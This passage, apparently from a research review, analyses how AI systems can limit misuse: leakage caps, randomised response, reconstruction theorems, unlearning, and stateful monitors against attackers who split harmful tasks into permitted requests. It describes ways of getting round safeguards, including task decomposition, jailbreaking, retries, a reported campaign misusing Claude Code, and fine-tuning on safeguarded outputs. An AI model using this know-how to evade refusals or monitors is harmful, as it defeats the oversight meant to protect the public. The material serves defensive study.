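| Only harmless, unrelated information | 5 bits | 5 bits (100%) | 0.25 bits (5%) |

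If the user wants exactly what the attacker wants, the bound is tight and no policy can do better than answering at random, so the 95% loss is unavoidable, as it was for the responder. If the user wants something unrelated, the formula gives 5.025 bits, which is more than there is to learn, so the bound has no effect.

In the mixed case, most of randomised response's 95% loss comes from sending blanks, and the cap itself requires a loss of only 9.5%. The system could instead always give the harmless 4.5 bits and add the dangerous detail one time in twenty, which would leak no more than randomised response and give the user 18 times as much information. Zamani and colleagues prove that some policy can always reach the bound when the full useful answer determines the private part, as it does here. They also give a formula for a policy that sometimes releases everything and otherwise sends the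 most informative reply that leaks nothing. This policy reaches the bound in the mixed case too.

This proof shows that a suitable reply exists, but an AI system would still have to write it. The bound also measures information in bits, which may not reflect what people need. A responder who receives 90.5% of the information may still be unable to clean the server if the missing part identifies the malware.

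### Do refusals give anything away?

The guarantee for randomised response assumes that a safe reply tells the attacker nothing, but database researchers found long ago that this can be false. Suppose someone learns that three confidential numbers add up to 15, and then asks for the largest. If the largest is 5, all three must be 5, so a system that refuses only when the true answer would expose the data will refuse. An attacker who knows this rule can infer all three numbers from the refusal. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* warn that denials can reveal sensitive data.

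In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed that the system decide whether to refuse without using the true answer to the new question. The attacker could have predicted that decision, so they learn nothing from it.

Randomised response passes this test because chance alone determines whether the system answers. A typical safety filter may fail the test. For example, if an attacker asks about four methods in turn, and the system dismisses three as useless but refuses to discuss the fourth, the attacker learns that the fourth works.

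The wording of a reply can leak information too. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret in its prompt, its harmless outputs still carried some information about the secret. The study concerned private data rather than dangerous knowledge, but it gives reason to doubt that an innocent-looking reply leaks nothing. A helpful partial answer written by the model may carry this risk, which a fixed blank string avoids.

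The assumption that safe replies have no value, by contrast, makes the fraction t overstate the loss whenever those replies are useful. Even a plain refusal can help a benign user a little by telling them to look elsewhere, and a good general explanation may help a lot.

### Can a company calculate the worst case?

The formula for t depends on L, the largest expected leakage from any single question. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of k questions becomes increasingly difficult, so they cap the leakage from each question. But finding L still means considering every prompt that anyone could write. In the worked example, L was 0.5 bits only because no answer could settle more than one detail. If an attacker could ask for all 20 details in one question, L would be 10 bits and t would fall to 0.0025, or one answer in 400.

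An estimate of L that is too low breaks the guarantee, and testing cannot rule out such an error. If the company believes L is 0.5 bits when it is really 2, it will still answer one request in twenty, and total leakage over 20 questions could reach 2 bits instead of 0.5.

L also depends on which initial beliefs the company includes. The cap may not hold for a real attacker whose beliefs are left out, but including every conceivable belief may make L so large that the system hardly answers anything. Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data privacy, where adding enough possible beliefs would make their guarantees add up reliably but ruin utility, because many of those beliefs are unrealistic.

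*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proves a different kind of limit, which compares a system's outputs with those of a safe reference. Its method can decline to answer, and for a fixed prompt it leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the reference leaks, where R is a chosen level of risk. This bound does not require a company to model attackers' beliefs, but it gives no protection against anything the reference would reveal. If the supposedly safe models explain malware persistence in full, the combined system may too.

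### Does every request need the same t?

The formula takes L from the most dangerous question and applies the resulting t to every question. Someone asking about gardening would then get a blank reply 95% of the time because somebody else might ask about malware, and no company would run a general-purpose system this way.

A company could use randomised response only for dual-use requests. Most benign users would then lose nothing, but those with dual-use requests would still keep only 5% of the system's utility. The company would also have to be sure that the requests it exempts leak nothing, but inferential adversaries choose questions that seem harmless.

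A more precise version would set t for each question based on that question's worst-case leakage. With a cap of 0.025 bits, the system would answer 5% of requests that could leak 0.5 bits, 25% of those that could leak 0.1 bits, and all of those that could leak no more than 0.025 bits. Each reply would still meet the cap, so the guarantee would be as strong as before. To keep refusals uninformative, t would have to depend on the question and not on the true answer.

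This version would spare most gardeners, but the company would need a reliable estimate of L for every question, because errors would add up quickly. For example, the company would always answer a question that it estimates leaks 0.02 bits. If such questions actually leak 0.2 bits each, 20 of them could leak 4 bits.

### Leakage in practice

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage through ordinary filters in the experiment described earlier, but they did not test randomised response. Only their October 2024 preprint gives the leakage as numbers, for 35 questions on hazardous biology and 64 on chemistry. The attacking models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the target had 70 billion. The table gives average leakage with standard errors.

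| Attacking model | Approach | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Permitted questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 8B | Permitted questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreaking | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 8B | Jailbreaking | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

These figures show that filters let through a measurable amount of hazardous information, but a company cannot use them to set t. They are averages over a few dozen questions, and the formula needs the worst case. They also measure a slightly different quantity from the one in the theorems. The experiment scored only the option known to be correct, so an attacker who went from 25% to certainty would score 2 bits. The theorems use expected leakage. For a calibrated attacker who does not yet know which of four options is correct, this is at most 0.5 bits for any one option, because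 the reply has only a one-in-four chance of confirming it. A company that took L from one calculation and its cap from the other would get the wrong t.

The results are also from 2024. More capable attacking models could raise leakage by asking better questions, but they would also already know more, leaving less to learn. Glukhov and colleagues expected open-weight models to get better at dividing up questions and to extract much more from stronger systems.

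The conference version used more questions (126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity), three attacking models and four targets, but reports leakage only in charts. Attackers again learned more on average from permitted questions than from jailbreaking. Results differed between subjects partly because of the questions used. Many cybersecurity questions depended on a specific piece of code, which the attacking models often left out. For some chemistry questions, the answer was a single fact that could not usefully be divided.

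One of the four targets had undergone unlearning, a form of retraining meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning reduced the model's score on the full set of hazardous-knowledge questions from 66% to 37.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 82.4% to 76%. Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to search for the settings with the best balance, so better-chosen settings might have preserved more general knowledge. Attackers using permitted questions still extracted hazardous information from the model, and unlearning did not guarantee a limit on how much they could extract.

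## Do reconstruction theorems from data privacy apply to hazardous knowledge?

Glukhov and colleagues start from a cap on what an attacker can learn and work out how much a system can answer under it. Data privacy researchers have also asked how accurate answers can be before an attacker can reconstruct the secrets behind them. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that someone who asks enough questions about a database can recover almost every confidential entry, even if the answers contain errors. If the same were true of conversations with an AI system, slightly vague answers would not keep a dangerous procedure secret. A company would have to make the answers so vague that they also lost much of their value to benign users.

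### Recovering secrets from approximate totals

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a simple model. A database holds n secret bits, one for each person, such as 1 if the person has a certain infection and 0 if not. In each question, the attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have the infection. The attacker can define the group by harmless characteristics, such as eye colour and month of birth, without naming anyone. The system's answers are inexact, but each is within some error E of the true number.

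Dinur and Nissim's simpler attack assumes unlimited time. The attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then looks for a list of n bits that fits every answer to within E. Such a list always exists, because the true list fits. Any list that fits is wrong about at most 4E people.

To prove this, consider the group of people whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as healthy. The attacker asked about every group, including this one. Everyone in it is infected, so the true count is the size of the group, while the count from the attacker's list is zero. Both counts are within E of the system's answer and therefore within 2E of each other, so the group contains at most 2E people. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as infected, so it contains at most 4E mistakes in total. If E is 5% of the database's size, the attacker gets at least 80%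 of the bits right.

Suppose a database records that, of four patients, Ana and Ben are infected and Cleo and Dan are not. The system answers each question with two neighbouring numbers, one of which is correct, which is the same as giving their midpoint with an error of 0.5. Before the first question, 16 lists of infected patients are possible.

| Group in the question | True number infected | System's answer | Lists that still fit |
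|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 or 1 | 16 |
| All four | 2 | 1 or 2 | 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | 1 or 2 | 7 |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Ana, Ben and Dan | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The question about Ana alone tells the attacker nothing. After the fifth answer, however, only the true list fits, although no answer was exact.

The attacker was lucky with the last two answers. The theorem guarantees only that the attacker makes at most two mistakes (4 × 0.5), and a system that chose its answers carefully could prevent them from doing better. For example, if a list has Ana and Cleo infected, its count of infected people in any group is within one of the true count, so the system could always give an answer that fits both lists.

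### A faster attack

Asking about every group is impossible for a large database, since even 100 people would require more than 10³⁰ questions. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer, a number proportional to the number of people. The attacker asks about random groups, uses linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, to find values between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

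This attack works if the error E is well below the square root of n, the number of people in the database. The number of mistakes is then very likely at most a constant multiple of E². In a database of 10,000 people, whose square root is 100, an error of 10 gives an E² of 100, or 1% of the database. An error of 100 gives an E² of 10,000, which is the size of the whole database, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

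A simple defence shows why the attack cannot tolerate much more error. The system discards a random half of the records and doubles the totals for the rest. This produces an error roughly on the order of the square root of n, and the attacker can only guess at the discarded half. But the system may still reveal everything about the half it kept. Cohen and colleagues warn that preventing reconstruction does not mean preserving privacy. Similarly, stopping an attacker from assembling a whole procedure is easier than meeting a leakage cap.

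Giving some wildly wrong answers would not be a reliable defence either. An attacker with unlimited time can succeed even if only 51% of the answers are accurate, and an efficient attack exists if at least 75% are.

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, sum up these results as the fundamental law of information recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". They stress that it applies to every technique for protecting data. Reconstruction has also worked in practice. Cohen and colleagues report that members of their group reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems built to prevent such attacks with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. They also report that the US Census Bureau demonstrated reconstruction on a larger scale in 2018.

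### Harmless facts and background knowledge

A single harmless answer can give an attacker what they need if they have the right background knowledge. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

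They ask readers to imagine that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman has learned relatively little. With the database, that person can work out Gross's height, even if she is not in it.

The proof generalises this example. If a database gives useful answers that are hard to guess, someone who knows those answers can use them as a key to encode a secret. The coded message is useless by itself, but anyone who then consults the database gets the key. The method also works if the database adds noise to its answers, as long as the answers stay close to the truth. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", although they concede that the attacker in their proof is "arguably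 contrived".

This result carries over to AI systems fairly directly because it does not depend on totals. Suppose an accomplice leaves a note saying that the code for a laboratory's storeroom is the year a certain opera was first performed. An AI system that answers questions about opera will then reveal the code. No useful system can guarantee that its answers will never help anyone do harm, whatever that person already knows, so a leakage cap has to specify which initial beliefs it covers. The practical danger is smaller than the theorem might suggest, since most of the harm in this case comes from the note.

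Dwork and Naor also explain why encryption can come close to Dalenius's goal while databases cannot. The recipient of an encrypted message has a key that an eavesdropper lacks, but the user of a database and the attacker are the same party, so no key can distinguish them. Similarly, the system cannot tell the responder from the intruder in the earlier example if it sees only their requests.

### From databases to dangerous procedures

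To apply Dinur and Nissim's theorem to hazardous knowledge, we need a counterpart for each part of the model.

| In the database | In a conversation with an AI system |
|---|---|
| The secret bits | The details of a dangerous procedure |
| Questions about the totals for groups | Harmless questions that bear on some of the details |
| Error in the answers | Vagueness in the answers |
| A list that is right about most people | A procedure with most of the details right |

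Under this reading, an attacker who received reasonably precise answers to enough harmless questions could work out most of the procedure. Dinur and Nissim's proof does not establish this, because it covers only totals over groups. Hazardous knowledge also differs from a database in ways that can help either the attacker or the defender.

Differential privacy, the main remedy for reconstruction, does not carry over to hazardous knowledge because it protects individual records, not general findings. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. A system can often achieve this with random noise that hides one person but hardly affects a total over thousands. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer might then raise a smoker's premiums, but differential privacy does not treat this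 as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker.

Hazardous knowledge is more like the finding about smoking than like one smoker's medical record. If a thousand documents describe a dangerous method, an AI model trained with enough noise to hide any one of them could still learn the method. Dwork and Naor point out that the guarantee weakens as the protected group grows, and they want it to, because a database is meant to reveal facts about large groups. A company that wants to withhold a general fact therefore needs some other defence.

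### Which questions expose the secret?

Dinur and Nissim's simpler proof relies on totals in only one step. That step requires that, for every list with many mistakes, at least one question has a clearly different answer under that list than under the true one. Asking about every group guarantees this. The same reasoning would apply to a dangerous procedure if the system gave precise answers to a set of questions that ruled out every seriously wrong version.

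The answers to many harmless questions don't help an attacker narrow down the possibilities, which helps the defender. A general account of how an operating system starts its programs is the same whichever method a particular piece of malware uses, so even a perfect answer would not tell an attacker which method it was. Databases have similar exceptions. Cohen and colleagues mention histograms, which count people in separate categories, and threshold questions, such as how many people are below a certain age. A system can protect privacy for these questions with noise much smaller than the square root of n.

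A company can also choose which details to be vague about. If it consistently leaves out one temperature or setting, repeating the question will not reveal it. This is like discarding half the database, except that the company can discard the most dangerous part and answer everything else exactly. The only benign users harmed are those who need the missing detail.

Answers in prose can contain far more information than totals. An exact total for a group drawn from 1,000 people has at most 1,001 possible values, so it conveys less than 10 bits. An attacker therefore needs at least 101 totals to recover one secret bit about each person. A page of explanation might settle dozens of details at once, so an attacker would need to ask fewer questions.

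Researchers have extended reconstruction results from totals to learning algorithms. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that, for one well-studied class of learning problems, any algorithm that is accurate on every source of data allows reconstruction on at least one. The theorem is about recovering training data rather than dangerous procedures. It is also a worst-case result, so a particular model trained on particular data may not be vulnerable.

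### Can related facts fill the gap?

Withholding a detail works only if the attacker cannot infer it from something else. The secret bits in a database can be unrelated, so knowing that one patient is infected may not help an attacker infer whether another is. But the parts of a procedure usually have to fit together, so an attacker who knows some of them and understands the subject can often rule out most possibilities for the rest.

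Research on unlearning gives some idea of how hard it is to remove a fact that other facts imply. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and taught this information to four language models. A model that has forgotten who someone's child is may still know who that person's husband is and who the child's father is. An attacker who extracts both facts can deduce the missing one. Wu and colleagues call unlearning deep if the remaining facts no longer imply the one that was removed.

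Wu and colleagues tried to remove one fact at a time with four common methods. The methods could remove the target fact itself without much damage, but when the goal was to make it impossible to deduce from other facts, they either failed or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts. A perfect method would have done better, because it is often enough to remove one fact from each chain of reasoning that leads to the target. For more than half of the facts tested, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would have prevented the deduction.

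*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found the same problem with real-world facts. After unlearning removed from one model the fact that an architecture firm created a building in Toronto, another model could still infer it from two facts the first had kept, one linking the firm to a property company and the other linking that company to the building. When unlearning left more than 80% of the neighbouring facts intact, most of the facts that supported such inferences also survived.

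Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to find the least damaging set of facts to remove from a model. For each of 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels, they searched for chains of facts from which a model could work it out. Removing any one fact breaks a chain, but a target may have many chains, so they used an algorithm that finds the least damaging set of facts whose removal breaks every known chain.

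The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods. The forgetting score measures how far the chains have weakened, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete removal. The last column shows how often the model still gave its original answer to questions about neighbouring facts.

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
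| Gemma | Targets and the cheapest set | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen | Targets and the cheapest set | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% |

For Qwen, careful selection achieved most of the forgetting with little damage, so much of the damage from removing everything was avoidable. For Gemma, it left many chains usable. The last column understates the loss because it excludes the supporting facts, which someone might have wanted for other reasons. Forgetting became less effective with more targets. Qwen's average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the chains.

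Family trees and novels have unusually clear rules of inference, so these percentages may not hold for chemistry or computer security. The experiments also changed the information stored in a model, whereas a response policy changes only the model's answers. But developers who want to withhold a dangerous detail face the same choice between leaving the facts that imply it available and withholding those facts from people who want them for other purposes.

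Harmless material can pass on general competence as well as individual facts. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

### Does one missing step stop the attacker?

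An attacker who recovers 80% of a medical database does serious harm, because each correct entry exposes another patient, but 80% of a procedure may be worthless if the procedure fails unless every step is right. This difference is probably the defender's greatest advantage, though it helps less when the attacker can easily test their guesses.

Suppose a procedure has 20 details with two possible values each, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible versions works. With a 5% error, the simpler theorem would guarantee the attacker a version with at most four mistakes, leaving at most 6,196 versions to try. Testing them all would take less than five days at one minute per test, but more than a century at one week per test. The same partial reconstruction could therefore be nearly as good as the full answer for someone testing software on their own computer, but almost useless to someone who needs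 a week in the laboratory for each test.

Public information further reduces the number of possible versions. If 12 of the 20 details are in textbooks, only 256 versions remain before the attacker asks the system anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already accessible online, and that AI systems let novices find it and put it in context faster than they could with internet searches alone. Refusing to repeat the 12 published details would therefore slow some attackers but not keep those details secret.

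An attacker with a complete set of instructions may still be unable to carry them out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skill needed to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and rarely write down. Dinur and Nissim's model has no equivalent barrier, because its attacker only wants to learn the bits in a database.

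Experts disagree about how much protection this gives. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, concludes that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, but it also cites an analysis arguing that these barriers are overstated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can help users solve practical problems over live video and audio. If they get better at this, a lack of skill will be less of a barrier.

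### How many questions does an attacker need?

The reconstruction theorems show what an attacker can achieve with enough questions. A defender would also like to know the smallest number that could possibly be enough. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin give this minimum:

number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the failure probability the attacker will accept, not a leakage cap, and I is the most information, in bits, that one reply can leak about the secret. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure and gets 0.5 bits from each reply would need at least 14 queries, since log₂ 100 is about 6.6. Halving the leakage would raise the minimum to 27.

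As stated, the formula is not always correct. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the system simply reveals it, the reply leaks 1 bit. The formula then requires at least seven queries for a 1% chance of failure, but one is enough. The same paper contains a safer version for a secret with K equally likely values:

number of queries ≥ [(1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1] / I

For the procedure with 20 two-way details, log₂ K is 20. If the attacker accepts a 10% chance of failure, they need at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits. The minimum number of queries depends on how much each reply leaks, assuming that this limit holds whatever the attacker has already learned:

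| Most that one reply can leak | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 17 |
| 0.5 bits | 34 |
| 0.1 bits | 170 |
| 0.025 bits | 680 |

The first formula would give a minimum of seven queries at 0.5 bits, so its minimum can be too low as well as too high. The safer version gives a negative minimum for a yes-or-no secret, which is useless to a defender. It also assumes that the attacker starts with no idea which values are right. An attacker who already knows most of the details needs fewer bits and may need far fewer queries.

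Kaneko and Baldwin tested the first formula on seven language models with three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had unlearned. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was close to inversely proportional to the measured leakage, as the formula predicts. Attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred if they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. Attacks that did not adapt needed far more queries and did not follow the predicted pattern.

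In these tests, an attack succeeded if it reproduced most of a hidden text or if a safety classifier flagged the reply as harmful. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much the model's output revealed about whether the attack had succeeded. They did not test attackers who combine permitted answers to learn something dangerous. To use the formula against an inferential adversary, a company would need to know the maximum any reply could leak about the dangerous knowledge. That maximum is as hard to establish as the worst-case leakage L in randomised response.

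## Can tracking requests over time avoid the cost?

If an attack needs many answers, a company could track the answers each person has received and refuse only the one that would complete something dangerous. An incident responder who asks one question about persistence would then get a full reply. An intruder who asks the same question would get the same reply, but would be refused before collecting all the answers the attack needs.

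A stateful monitor takes earlier requests into account, as the per-user records in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* did. Real attackers do divide up their tasks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. The attackers gave it small tasks that each looked like defensive work, and Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

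How much history a monitor needs depends on the attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, finds that some harmful aims can be detected within one conversation and others only across several.

In the model that Sun and colleagues use to study divided-up tasks, a monitor with a record of who received every answer could stop every attack without refusing any benign requests. It would block only the answer that completes a task, which benign users never reach. Real companies don't know who receives every answer, so how much usefulness they lose by tracking requests depends on how well they can guess.

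### Which answers end up together?

In Sun and colleagues' model, a harmful task consists of several operations, each a piece of functionality such as a function that a larger program will call. No single operation is enough to complete the task, and benign users want each of them too. A matched benign request asks for the same operation as an attacker's request but comes from someone who will not combine the answer with the others. An attack succeeds once the attacker has an answer for every operation.

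A company can link some requests through accounts, timing and other metadata. Sun and colleagues call a set of linked requests a "visible group". They call a person or team that pools its answers an "access coalition". Visible groups and access coalitions don't always match, because one person may have several accounts and a whole office may share one.

Three accounts with no recorded connection might each request one of the three operations that an attack requires. One attacker may control all three accounts, or they may belong to three programmers at different companies. The AI provider's records are the same either way, so a policy that relies on them must treat both cases alike. If it allows the answers that honest programmers request, it also allows the attacker to get them.

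More analysis of the same records cannot distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues prove that classifier scores, summaries and even draft replies would be the same in both if the system computes them from the requests. The same problem arose with a single request from the responder or the intruder. Here it extends to a whole history of requests, and the total variation distance between the two cases is still 0. A company would need information from outside the records, such as verified identities, to tell them apart.

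### Stopping attackers who get one attempt

A company that cannot tell who is pooling answers can still disrupt attacks by refusing some of the requests those attacks depend on. Sun and colleagues prove how many benign requests the company must refuse to do this, even with the best possible policy. They assume role exchangeability, which means that each request matching an operation is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the company can observe.

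If ten benign users and one attacker ask for the same operation, a policy that refuses the attacker half the time must also refuse five of the benign users on average. But the attacker needs every operation, so the company only has to withhold one. It refuses the fewest benign requests by withholding the operation that benign users ask for least.

This reasoning leads to the lowest attack success that any policy can achieve when each attacker gets one attempt per operation:

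attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

- Attack success is the chance that an attacker completes the least protected task.
- B is the average number of matched benign requests that the policy refuses during one attack campaign.
- D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. To calculate it, take the number of benign requests for each task's least requested operation and add these numbers up.

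For example, one task might have three operations with 10, 25 and 40 matched benign requests, and another might have two operations with 20 and 30. D is then 10 + 20 = 30. A company willing to refuse three benign requests on average can reduce attack success only to 90%, since 1 − 3/30 = 0.9.

To reach that figure, the company makes one random choice per campaign. With 10% probability, it refuses every request for each task's least requested operation, and otherwise it refuses nothing. If it made a separate random choice for each task, an attacker satisfied with completing either one would be more likely to succeed.

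Stopping every attack requires refusing a smaller share of benign requests than it did for a single question. There, the responder and the intruder wanted the same answer, so stopping every intruder meant refusing every responder. In this example, it means refusing 30 of 125 matched benign requests, or 24%, because a benign user needs one operation while an attacker needs them all. The company has to refuse benign requests only when every operation in the attacker's task has a legitimate use, since otherwise it could block the operation that has none.

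Sun and colleagues' main dataset has 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. Stopping every attack requires refusing 1,998 of the benign requests, or 17.54%. If the company may refuse only 1% of them, the attack success rate is at least 94%.

### Recognisable users make protection cheaper

The 17.54% figure is based on the assumption that benign users are as unfamiliar to the company as attackers are. But many customers use the same account for years. If attackers use new accounts and benign users use familiar ones, the company can use account history to help distinguish them, even though their requests are the same.

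Sun and colleagues analyse a simple rule that uses this difference. For one operation in each task, the company refuses the first request from any visible group it has not encountered before, and allows later requests from that group. They compare two extremes:

- **Recognisable benign users.** All the benign requests for an operation come from one lasting group. The rule refuses only the first of them, which means 91 refusals for 91 tasks, or about 0.8% of the 11,393 matched requests.
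- **Unrecognisable benign users.** Each benign user arrives in a new group, just as the attacker does. The rule then refuses every request for the chosen operations, which costs 17.54%.

The rule stops every one-attempt attack in both cases. The tasks and requests are the same, so the twentyfold difference in lost usefulness comes entirely from how well the company can recognise its benign users. A service that allows anonymous use would be closer to the extreme where more usefulness is lost.

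Most services probably fall in between, so Sun and colleagues generated 800 random groupings and allowed the rule to refuse 1% of matched benign requests in each. The median attack success was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. A company that does not know how its users are grouped could be badly wrong about how much protection it is getting.

### What do retries change?

People often repeat or rephrase a request after a refusal, whether or not they have good intentions. Sun and colleagues extend their result to a system in which everyone can make up to R attempts at each operation:

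attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β)))

- β is the share of matched benign requests that the system refuses, counting every repeated attempt as a request.
- R is the maximum number of attempts per operation.
- d is the share of benign users whom the company would have to turn away to stop every task. It equals D divided by the total number of matched benign requests if no benign users are recognisable, and it is smaller if some are.

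The formula comes from counting refusals. If the policy disrupts a task with probability x, it must turn away a share dx of benign users, each of whom makes R attempts before giving up. The system therefore refuses an average of R × dx requests per benign user, out of an average total of 1 + (R − 1)dx. Setting β equal to the ratio of refused requests to total requests and solving for x gives the fraction in the formula.

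When d = 0.0506, which corresponds to the median of the random groupings, and β = 1%, attack success with one attempt is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80%. With two attempts, R − (R − 1)β is 1.99, so attack success rises to 1 − 0.01/(0.0506 × 1.99), or about 90%. With sixteen attempts, it is about 99%.

The table also shows the same calculation for the two extremes. In every case, the company refuses at most 1% of matched benign requests.

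| Attempts allowed | Benign users recognisable (d = 0.80%) | Median grouping (d = 5.06%) | Benign users unrecognisable (d = 17.54%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 16 | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

Even in the most favorable case, a company that could stop every one-attempt attack would fail to stop more than a third of attackers who tried twice.

Part of this rise comes from counting requests instead of people. With sixteen attempts and a median grouping, a 1% refusal rate means that only about one benign user in 1,600 never gets an answer. Suppose the company instead let 1% of benign users go without an answer. Sun and colleagues show that attack success is then 1 − f/d, where f is the share of benign users who never get an answer, so it stays at 80% regardless of the number of attempts. But about 14% of all matched benign requests would be refused, because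 the users who are turned away keep trying.

A company can withstand retries if it refuses the same operation every time, but not if it makes a new random choice for each attempt. If a policy independently refuses 90% of attempts at an operation, 10% of attackers who try once will get through, compared with 81% of those who try sixteen times.

Attackers also learn more from refusals than the company does, because the company cannot tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or a benign user. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, attackers who adapted to the system's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach.

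### How did actual defences perform?

These formulas describe an ideal defender that recognises every operation perfectly. Sun and colleagues also tested defences that have to interpret ordinary text.

The study started with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran the code only in an isolated environment. To qualify, a task had to be refused outright by two commercial models. A smaller model acting as the attacker also had to fail at the task alone but succeed when given answers to separate, permitted requests. Automatic tests checked each answer and the finished program. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every operation.

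A language model created the benign requests by rewriting the attack requests for legitimate settings. Sun and colleagues kept a rewrite only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the original. They then rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so that a defence could not succeed by recognising particular wording. They also collected 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

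Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They chose its settings on one set of tasks and tested it on others, some similar to those used to develop the defences and some from 11 new families. The table shows results for attackers who got one attempt.

| Defence | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched benign requests refused | Attack success, new families | Matched benign requests refused |
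|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Language model with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Record of operations recognised by similarity | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Three other stateful designs | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
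| Exact knowledge of every request | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No deployable defence reduced attack success below 97% while staying within both caps. On the new families, the defences that stopped many attacks did so by refusing far more benign requests than the cap allowed.

The results also depend on how many benign users want the same operations as the attacker. When Sun and colleagues kept only one benign request for each attack request, two of the stateful defences let through 40% and 65% of attacks on the new families on the first attempt. With five attempts, they let through 84% and 100%.

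The defender with exact knowledge always knew which operation a request would provide, and it refused any request that would complete a task. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but also refused 22.3% of matched benign requests on the similar tasks and 25.5% on the new families, because unrelated users' requests often combined to complete a task by coincidence. When it kept a separate record for each visible group, it refused no benign requests but stopped no attacks from accounts that the company could not link.

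Some of that cost was avoidable. On the similar tasks, a policy that knew in advance which operation in each task had the fewest benign requests would have refused about 17% of benign requests. No policy can refuse fewer than that if it has to stop every attack without knowing who is combining the answers.

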